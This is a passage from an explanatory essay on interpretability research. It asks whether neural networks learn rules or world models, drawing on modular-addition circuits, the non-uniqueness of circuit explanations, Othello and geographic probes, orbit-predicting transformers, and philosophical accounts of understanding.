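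The ordinary network used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which multiplies sines and cosines as in the identities above. Attention makes this multiplication possible. The network with constant attention used what they call the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. This midpoint lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. This requires only an operation like absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

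In our example with modulus 5, the pizza score is

score(c) = |cos(π(a − b)/5)| · cos(2π(a + b − c)/5)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it does affect the margin. Modulo 5, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 equal 2. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.809 for 3 + 4 and only 0.309 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart on the circle. Rotating the angle for a wouldn't distinguish the algorithms, because it would shift both algorithms' answers in the same way.

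Zhong and colleagues also tested the prediction that a pizza network's score for the right answer should depend on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the score is independent of distance, the network with constant attention got 0.17 and the ordinary one got 0.85. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in the internal vector for a and in the one for b. The responses should match if the network averages the vectors, because an average treats them alike, but they should generally differ if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

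"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports an intervention that cut the internal vectors down to a single circle. In the constant-attention network, accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected when the two points are nearly opposite and their midpoint is close to the centre. In the ordinary network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, so someone who had considered only the clock formula might have called it a decent approximation, even though it was the wrong account.

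Both teams also found circles that the networks barely used. An analyst who looked only at the input vectors would have counted these too. Nanda and colleagues saw six frequencies in their network's input vectors, but only five mattered later in the computation. In the pizza network, three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, while their three companion circles gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions helped earlier in training but no longer do.

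So the first dispute ended with each account being right about some networks. Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the algorithms as they varied a network's width and the strength of its attention, along with some networks that used neither. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) then proposed that clock and pizza networks approximate the same map from a torus to a circle and differ in the steps between. Each point on the torus, the surface of a ring, represents a pair of angles, and each point on the circle represents a sum of angles. If so, whether the networks have learned "the same rule" depends on whether the intermediate steps are part of the rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) took the circles as established and studied why training produces them.

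### Representations or cosets

A similar dispute arose over other operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements in which one can combine any two and undo any one, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work of Nanda and colleagues from addition to such groups. According to the summary of this idea in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the network turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices to imitate the group. This assignment of matrices is called a representation. For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations, so adding angles is a special case.

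*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offered a rival account based on cosets, which are blocks of elements that share some feature. For example, all the shuffles that leave the same card on top form a coset. On this account, a neuron may respond identically to every shuffle in a coset, so the network could combine many partial facts about where cards end up. This dispute doesn't arise for addition modulo 5 or 113, because a group with a prime number of elements has no cosets except single elements and the whole group.

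*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared the accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. Without understanding the network, one has to check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good account should allow a shorter proof. If a neuron is constant on each coset, for instance, it is enough to check one element from each. Gaps in the coset account hindered such a proof, but a refined account based on representations gave informative lower bounds on accuracy for most of the trained networks. In this account, each neuron is labelled with a representation and a related structure. The labels define an idealised network, which is then used to prove a minimum accuracy for the real one.

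This is a stricter standard than a plausible explanation of the neurons, because a proof has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. It favours the account based on representations for the networks where the proof gives an informative bound. It doesn't show that the coset patterns weren't real, and the other networks may work differently.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers have given at least three accounts of how they add. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a sum within a certain range, and together favour the right answer. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in 2025 that models use trigonometry, much like the clock algorithm. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku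 adds 36 and 59. They described one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that looked up its last digit from the 6 and the 9.

These descriptions conflict less than they sound. A circle with a period of 10 records a number's last digit. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 picks out one part of that circle, and one could equally call it a heuristic or an entry in a look-up table. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both Nikankin's group and Kantamneni and Tegmark for the finding that language models represent numbers on several circles. The accounts do differ about states that correspond to no whole number. If a model adds angles, turning one of them slightly should shift the scores smoothly, as in the 36° test, but this doesn't follow if the model uses a look-up table.

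*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months, weekdays and hours. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the model reuses its ordinary base-10 addition for all of them. That addition uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but none with a period of 7, 12 or 24. So the model can answer which month is six months after August as if it followed a rule about a cycle of months, although the part that adds has no such cycle. This is why even an obvious guess, such as that the model uses a circle with twelve positions, is worth checking.

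Work on related abilities now makes more careful claims. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct comparison. When comparing 900 metres with 2 kilometres, "choose the bigger number" and "choose the bigger unit" would both be such cues. The paper presents its weighted combination of cues as a simpler, higher-level account of the model's answers, and states that its methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism behind those answers.

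### How many explanations fit one network?

There are good reasons for that caution. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit in it.

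A network could compute XOR in many ways. It might compute "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Or it might compute "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then check whether either is true. These procedures have the same outputs but different intermediate variables, so they are different hypotheses about what the network computes internally.

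The researchers first looked for circuits that do the task, then interpreted their neurons as logical steps. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or over 45,000 explanations in all. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for activations that match its variables. They tested only two algorithms and found matches for both, in 159 different places or arrangements, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

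As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but multiple explanations remained.

The totals may overstate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by a single spare connection count as separate explanations. XOR also has only four kinds of input, so swapping states between runs tests few distinct cases. Neither point explains away two different algorithms both passing perfectly. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this didn't identify a single explanation, and they see no reason to dismiss a quite different one because it needs one more node.

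They couldn't enumerate the circuits of a language model and left open whether the problem also occurs there. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it does to some extent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that modest changes to the inputs lead a search to different but functionally interchangeable circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative circuits in language models from three families. They were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

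### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues used simple maps between neurons and variables. More complicated maps create a bigger problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes a few further conditions, mainly that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every output.

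Our table of 25 sums shows how this can happen. When the inputs are 3 and 4, only the neuron for that pair is active. We can define a map that translates this pattern into two angles, 216° and 288°, and each of the other 24 patterns into its own pair of angles. To "rotate the angle for a", we translate the pattern into angles, add 72° to the first one and translate back. The result is the pattern for 4 and 4, and the network outputs 3. The table passes this test for adding angles even though the angles exist only in the map.

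Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps also matter in practice. Researchers usually train the map to make the network match the algorithm, a method called distributed alignment search. The team tried this on the task with two pairs of items. Linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, matched the algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. With flexible non-linear maps this difference disappeared, so the drop under linear maps need not mean that the network had finished with those variables by the third layer. Even a network with random weights scored over 80% with non-linear maps.

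They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task. Yet with a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. Those models can't have learned the rule, so the map must have supplied it.

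The one failure was a different algorithm for the task with pairs, which first copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. It stayed at around 50%, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. The researchers suspect that their maps weren't flexible enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data.

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the table if the table adds up its neurons' contributions. After a swap, the score for each answer is then one number from the original run plus one from the run that supplied the copied part, and no such sum can pick out the right answer for every pair. The restriction also has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in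 non-linear form, though it mentions small recurrent networks that do. It adds that some neuroscientists think even linear maps may be too permissive.

But restricting the search to linear maps assumes part of the answer. If we only look for variables that a network encodes linearly, we can't use the results to show that it encodes everything that way. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps followed a language model's own progress during training more closely than flexible maps did. This inclines them towards the linear view, though they admit that they can't justify the inclination formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task on their own.

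Another reply is to require the map to work on inputs not used to fit it. In the table, a map built from 24 patterns gives no information about the 25th. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on an entirely different set, it failed. This looks like the right kind of check, though ordinary test data may not be enough. Even in random networks, their flexible maps did well on new examples that resembled the old ones, which Sutter and colleagues say still needs explaining. The new inputs have to differ in some way that shouldn't matter under the proposed rule, such as which names appear. Evidence from inside a network can also change on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for some of the attention heads in the bracket study.

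### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that many of these problems arise because researchers state conclusions of one kind on evidence of another. They borrow a ladder of three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

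| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, would a given change have made it refuse? | A claim about that prompt | A claim about other prompts |

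A probe gives evidence at the first level, while ablation and patching give evidence at the second. If patching a set of components changes the output, those components are one way to control the behaviour, but there may be others, and the network may not need this one. Joshi and colleagues support other researchers' proposal to test both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting it stops the behaviour. They say that even both tests together don't rule out alternative routes.

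The same caution applies to steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations. If this makes the model more polite, the direction gives some control over politeness. But it may also affect other things, or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Claiming that the model represents politeness with this direction therefore requires more evidence, such as showing that the effect carries over to other kinds of text and combines sensibly with other changes.

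Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate their results. The wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports. They call this a pilot study and blame unsettled terminology more than bad findings. The figure also depends on how they read common verbs. They treat "encodes" as possibly implying a counterfactual claim, so their count includes claims that were meant to say only that a probe succeeded. Their complaint about the word is reasonable, but including these claims makes the figure a poor estimate of how many findings are wrong.

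Their highest level may be easier to reach in networks than in medicine. A doctor cannot treat a patient and also see how the same patient would have done untreated, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without changing an activation, and compare the results. Joshi and colleagues accept that it is an open question when patching answers a counterfactual question in a transformer. The difficulty is deciding what else should stay fixed while the activation changes, and drawing conclusions about interventions that nobody has run.

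### Does there have to be one explanation?

Another option is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does. They cite a dispute over whether distributed alignment search can activate "dormant pathways", which the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method answered in part that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know how the model produced that behaviour before anyone intervened.

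Joshi and colleagues raise a problem for the practical attitude too. Success on one set of tests supports a prediction about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would pass the tests but fail elsewhere. They suggest that researchers identify an *equivalence class*, meaning all the explanations they can't tell apart using the available evidence, and claim only what those explanations have in common. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can reveal differences between explanations that were in the same class.

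How small the class needs to be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the right group of directions may be enough for steering, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements within the group.

This approach works well for modular addition. Before anyone had measured how the scores depend on the distance between the inputs, the evidence about a circle-based network left both the clock and the pizza algorithm in the class. A researcher could still have claimed that the network represents numbers as angles and uses them to add, because both algorithms do. The claim that it multiplies sines and cosines required those measurements. The approach is less promising for the XOR network, because its 45,000 explanations may share little beyond the outputs. A claim restricted to what they share would then amount to conformity.

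## If internal states match the world, has the network learned the world's rule?

A rule for modular addition is about the sums and nothing else. A table of a planet's positions, however, records the effects of something outside the table. The positions lie on an ellipse, a pattern in the table, because a star pulls on the planet with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The table doesn't include that force, just as the pneumonia networks' inputs didn't include the intensive care that made asthma look protective.

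Language models are also trained on descriptions of the world, such as sentences about Paris, rather than on the world itself. Researchers have nevertheless found internal states that match things absent from the training data, such as the layout of a game board or the longitude of a city. Before concluding that a network has learned the rules of the world behind its data, we need to know whether it uses those states and how much of the match the data alone would produce.

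### Othello boards

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole board.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in order of play, with no colours and no board. On new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal about one time in 10,000.

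The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the network had random weights, so the probe wasn't just computing the board from the moves by itself. Linear probes got about 20% wrong. The next year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes succeed if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network had encoded the board in these terms, which the first researchers hadn't tried.

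Li's team also tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two lists differed by 0.12 moves on average, versus 2.68 when the team left the activations alone. The edits worked about as well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have been retrieving a game from its training data.

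This is good evidence that the network encodes the discs and uses them to choose moves, but weaker evidence that it encodes the rule for capturing discs. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, jylin04 and three colleagues described such a network's computation as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each suit certain arrangements of discs. If they are right, then by Davies's standard the network would have tacit knowledge of the narrow rules and would only conform to the general one.

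### Maps from word counts

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps inside Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the models on the names of about 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in location for places worldwide, 86% for places in the United States, and only 36% for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures had lived.

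When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to place that country's locations in roughly the right direction but not at the right position. So the probe had learned part of the map from the coordinates the researchers gave it.

A longstanding objection is that word counts already contain geographic information. For example, if three towns lie on a road between two cities, and newspapers mention a town and a city together more often the closer they are, then the counts reflect where each town lies on the road.

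| Town | Hours from western city | Mentions with western city | Mentions with eastern city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 8 |

A linear probe can then read each town's position from the counts without error:

hours = 2 + (eastern mentions − western mentions)/4

In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan found that they could estimate the relative locations of American cities from patterns of word use in newspapers. In 2026 Dhruva Karkada and colleagues derived such maps mathematically. They proved that simple models trained on counts of how often words occur together will arrange the words to reflect the distances between the things they name, provided that those counts depend only on those distances. Months form a circle, years form a curve, and a linear probe can recover the coordinates of cities. The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed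 every sentence that mentioned two of them, because many other words also vary with the season and so still indicated the order of the months.

The map can be there even if the objection is right. The counts above contain the towns' positions because of where the towns are, and on an informational theory of content, they may even represent those positions. But nobody would say that a table of word counts had worked out the geography behind the newspapers. A successful probe therefore can't establish that a language model has gone beyond the statistics of its text.

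Decoding a map from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity follows location or date and tested a few of them by ablation, but this covers only a small part of what their probes decoded. A more direct test would shift a city's internal coordinates eastward and check whether the model's answers about the city's time zone, neighbours and distance from other cities all changed to match. If the model had memorised these facts separately, we would have no reason to expect the answers to change together.

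### A network that predicts orbits

The orbit case comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It did this very well on new systems. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet had stayed where it was.

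Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses. Newton's theory did more, because the same quantities that predict an orbit also determine the force on the planet:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn to predict forces. They trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

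They next trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the forces at the two most similar points in its training data. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

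Anyone who knew Newton's law could have calculated the required forces in both tests. The force on a light planet can't normally be calculated from its positions alone, because its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But in the solar-system test, the researchers removed the masses by rescaling the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. In the larger test, they included two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. The product F·r² is constant along an orbit, so either of these forces is enough to calculate the others.

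Vafa and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each galaxy. According to their appendix, each "galaxy" was a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, so a point contains no information about which galaxy it belongs to. The five formulas more likely differ because the search was fitting predictions that follow no simple law. That is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law.

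### Testing what a network finds easy to learn

The force experiments are an example of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. It measures how a network extrapolates after further training on a small dataset, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations. If a network has learned a model of the world, its extrapolations should favour functions of the states in that model, such as the Othello board or the masses, positions and velocities of planets.

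For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the resulting predictions for pairs of new sequences:

R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

They rescaled both scores so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. A transformer that had learned to play legal moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to play had not helped.

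For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers got nearly the same result when they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again when they gave the network two labels from each test orbit.

They also suggest that the Othello networks instead favour information about which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart and 0.63 at telling apart boards that allow different moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense for a network whose training rewarded only legal moves.

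A network can encode every disc and use the discs to choose moves without favouring the board as a whole when it learns something new, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Li's team, whose probes read nearly the whole board. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict which colour had more discs. The transformer that already played Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Learning to play had therefore left something in the network that helps with questions about the board, even though the inductive bias scores didn't show it. A low score is evidence about what a network readily learns from a few examples, but doesn't prove that the network lacks the information.

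### Kepler or Newton?

In the main published reply to the orbit study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa's team presented the data. Vafa's team put each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started training with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the trained network could explain only 86% of the variation in the bins' true positions, and that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

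They trained new transformers on raw coordinates instead. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, which the researchers fixed by adding noise to the inputs during training. The networks now predicted orbits well, but what a probe could read from them depended on how many past positions they received:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
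|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

An R² of 1 means the probe explains all the variation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a long history fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, and one with a short history computes forces, as Newton did. The Keplerian network was more accurate over long periods.

This shows that small design choices can change which quantities a network encodes most clearly, but it doesn't show that the network with two positions had learned Newton's law. If a planet is at positions r₀, r₁ and r₂ at three times separated by a short interval Δt, its acceleration is approximately

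a ≈ (r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀)/Δt²

A network that receives r₀ and r₁ and correctly predicts r₂ may hold all three in its activations. A linear probe can then recover the acceleration, and therefore the direction and size of the force along each axis, regardless of how the network computed r₂. This doesn't account for the researchers' probes of the force's overall strength, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. But they acknowledge that they relied on linear probes, and they didn't intervene on the force or repeat the tests Vafa's team ran.

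Their task was also easier because every planet in their data orbited the same kind of star, so two positions were enough to determine the next. In the original study the star's mass varied, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the star pulls. A network limited to two positions would have failed at that task, however well it had learned Newton's law.

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentator objects to calling the orbit transformer a "foundation model", a term for large models with many uses. The objection matters for generalising from this network to commercial language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three of those, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without mentioning that these were forces, and asked for the rest. They repeated this for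 five solar systems, and most of the answers were poor. The models' training data must have included Newton's law many times, so the failure shows that a model can be trained on text about a law and still not apply it unprompted. The test was small and all three models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Understanding as finding real patterns

The orbit network clearly learned something about planets, and philosophers have tried to say what. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, starts from Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern in some data is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions that are clearly better than chance. The first requirement is

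L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the full list, L(H) is the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever details the hypothesis leaves out.

With 7,000 bins for each coordinate, recording a planet's position takes about 26 bits, so a thousand positions take about 26,000. An ellipse needs only five numbers: its size, how elongated it is, which way it points, where the planet starts and how long an orbit takes. At 32 bits each, that is 160 bits, plus the formula for turning them into positions. Ellipses are certainly real patterns. But Newton's description of the same orbit also needs five numbers, the star's pull and the planet's starting position and velocity in two dimensions, so it is hardly any shorter than Kepler's. Newton's laws are a much better summary of a wider range of data, since they also cover cannonballs, as Freeborn notes. For a network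 trained only on orbits, they offer little advantage over ellipses, which may be why the force appeared only when the inputs were severely restricted.

Freeborn accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He says Kepler understood more about orbits than Tycho Brahe, who had accurate observations but no principle behind them, and that Newton understood more than Kepler. On his account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model's terms to the target, and the system itself can derive predictions from the model.

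Under the last condition, a probe that researchers train afterwards doesn't count as part of the network's own competence, though it may show that the network carries certain information. A language model wouldn't count as understanding where Lyon is just because a probe can read Lyon's latitude from its activations. The model would have to use that information itself, for instance to answer whether Lyon is north of Marseille. The condition is also hard to apply to the force experiments of Vafa's team, because further training turns the network into a slightly different system.

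Freeborn requires more than compression, because a classifier can also compress its training data by using the background of a photograph as a shortcut. Predictions must also remain stable when irrelevant details change, and he adds that people's interests determine which details are irrelevant. The asthma pattern, for example, is real for an insurer forecasting deaths but not for a hospital deciding whom to admit. So we can't use this standard to determine whether a network has found a real pattern until someone specifies the range of cases.

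### Grades of understanding, and doubts about concepts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means the model has an internal state that unifies different appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means it connects such states into facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding means it replaces memorised facts with a mechanism that connects them.

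Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first kind is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. It reaches its highest activity only for that bridge, and amplifying it makes the model bring up the bridge when answering unrelated questions. The evidence covers both what activates the direction and what the direction does. The Othello network's board would be a plausible example of the second kind. For the third, they point to networks that move from memorising to a general method, as the modular addition network did.

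These distinctions help describe how far a network has got, but they are mostly about its internal organisation. A model trained on texts that all placed the bridge in Chicago could have an equally good internal state for the bridge and connect it just as firmly, but falsely, to Chicago. In modular addition, a network that finds a mechanism behind the sums can't be missing a deeper fact that produced them, whereas a network trained on orbits can find the ellipse that a thousand positions lie on without learning about the gravity that produced them.

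A network may also use patterns that people don't. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines the common story that networks succeed because they learn human concepts and store them in single units. He says that part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or changing it affects the concept's role in the prediction. These requirements resemble Harding's information and use conditions.

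He finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. Networks trained on one task can often be adapted to another, so they must pick up something general. But changes that people can't see may make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. One explanation is that networks also rely on fine textures that are correlated with certain animals but that people don't use. Such textures would be real patterns in the world but not human concepts.

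Freiesleben is more sceptical about single units. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues matched units in image classifiers to labelled regions of pictures. They counted a match if the overlap was at least 4% of the combined area, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do little harm, but this doesn't follow, because the remaining units may compensate when only some are removed. His doubts also don't apply directly to the directions Beckmann and Queloz rely on, since each spans many units.

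### From the network back to the world

Scientists often want to learn about the world by studying a network. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this a world-directed interpretation and distinguishes it from a model-directed one, which explains how the network reaches its outputs. He argues that a network's inputs and outputs represent things in the world because people have assigned them meanings such as "height in cm". But we have no general reason to believe that the units in between represent parts of the system being modeled.

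Duede therefore compares networks to highly idealised scientific models. One such model simulates flowing liquids on a flat grid, with time moving in steps. It gets the large-scale flow right, but a physicist who concluded that real water moves on a grid would be mistaken. Reading a law of gravity off the orbit transformer's internal workings could be the same kind of mistake, even if its predictions are accurate.

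The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to learning from such models is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the difficulty of seeing how the models work. She contrasts a network that recognises skin cancer with one that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network can help them learn more. The second lacks such evidence, and knowing every weight in it wouldn't supply any. Its success might depend on grooming or on how people pose.

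In 2022, Freiesleben and three colleagues described when researchers can learn about a phenomenon from a trained model. If training penalises squared errors, the best possible predictor is E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among cases with inputs X. An accurate network approximates this average, whatever happens inside it. Researchers can use the network to answer a scientific question if they can state the question in terms of the distribution of inputs and outcomes, the best predictor would answer it, and a predictor close to the best one would give nearly the same answer. They should also estimate the error in their answer. When they fill in unknown inputs, they should use the observational form of v(S), which keeps to realistic cases.

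These conditions let researchers ask, for example, how the risk of death varies with age among pneumonia patients under existing care. Researchers can't ask what would happen if hospitals changed that care unless they add causal assumptions. They also can't ask about cases that never occur, because, as Freiesleben points out, the best predictor has no fixed value for them. A network trained on the box of red squares and blue circles therefore can't help anyone find out which red circles the shop accepts.

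Researchers can sometimes recover a law from a network when they build enough background knowledge into it. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Lemos and colleagues trained a different kind of network on orbits and obtained Newton's law of gravitation from it. Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's laws of motion, including the rule that force equals mass times acceleration. One part of the network therefore represented a force before training began, and the network only had to learn from the data how that force depends on mass and distance.
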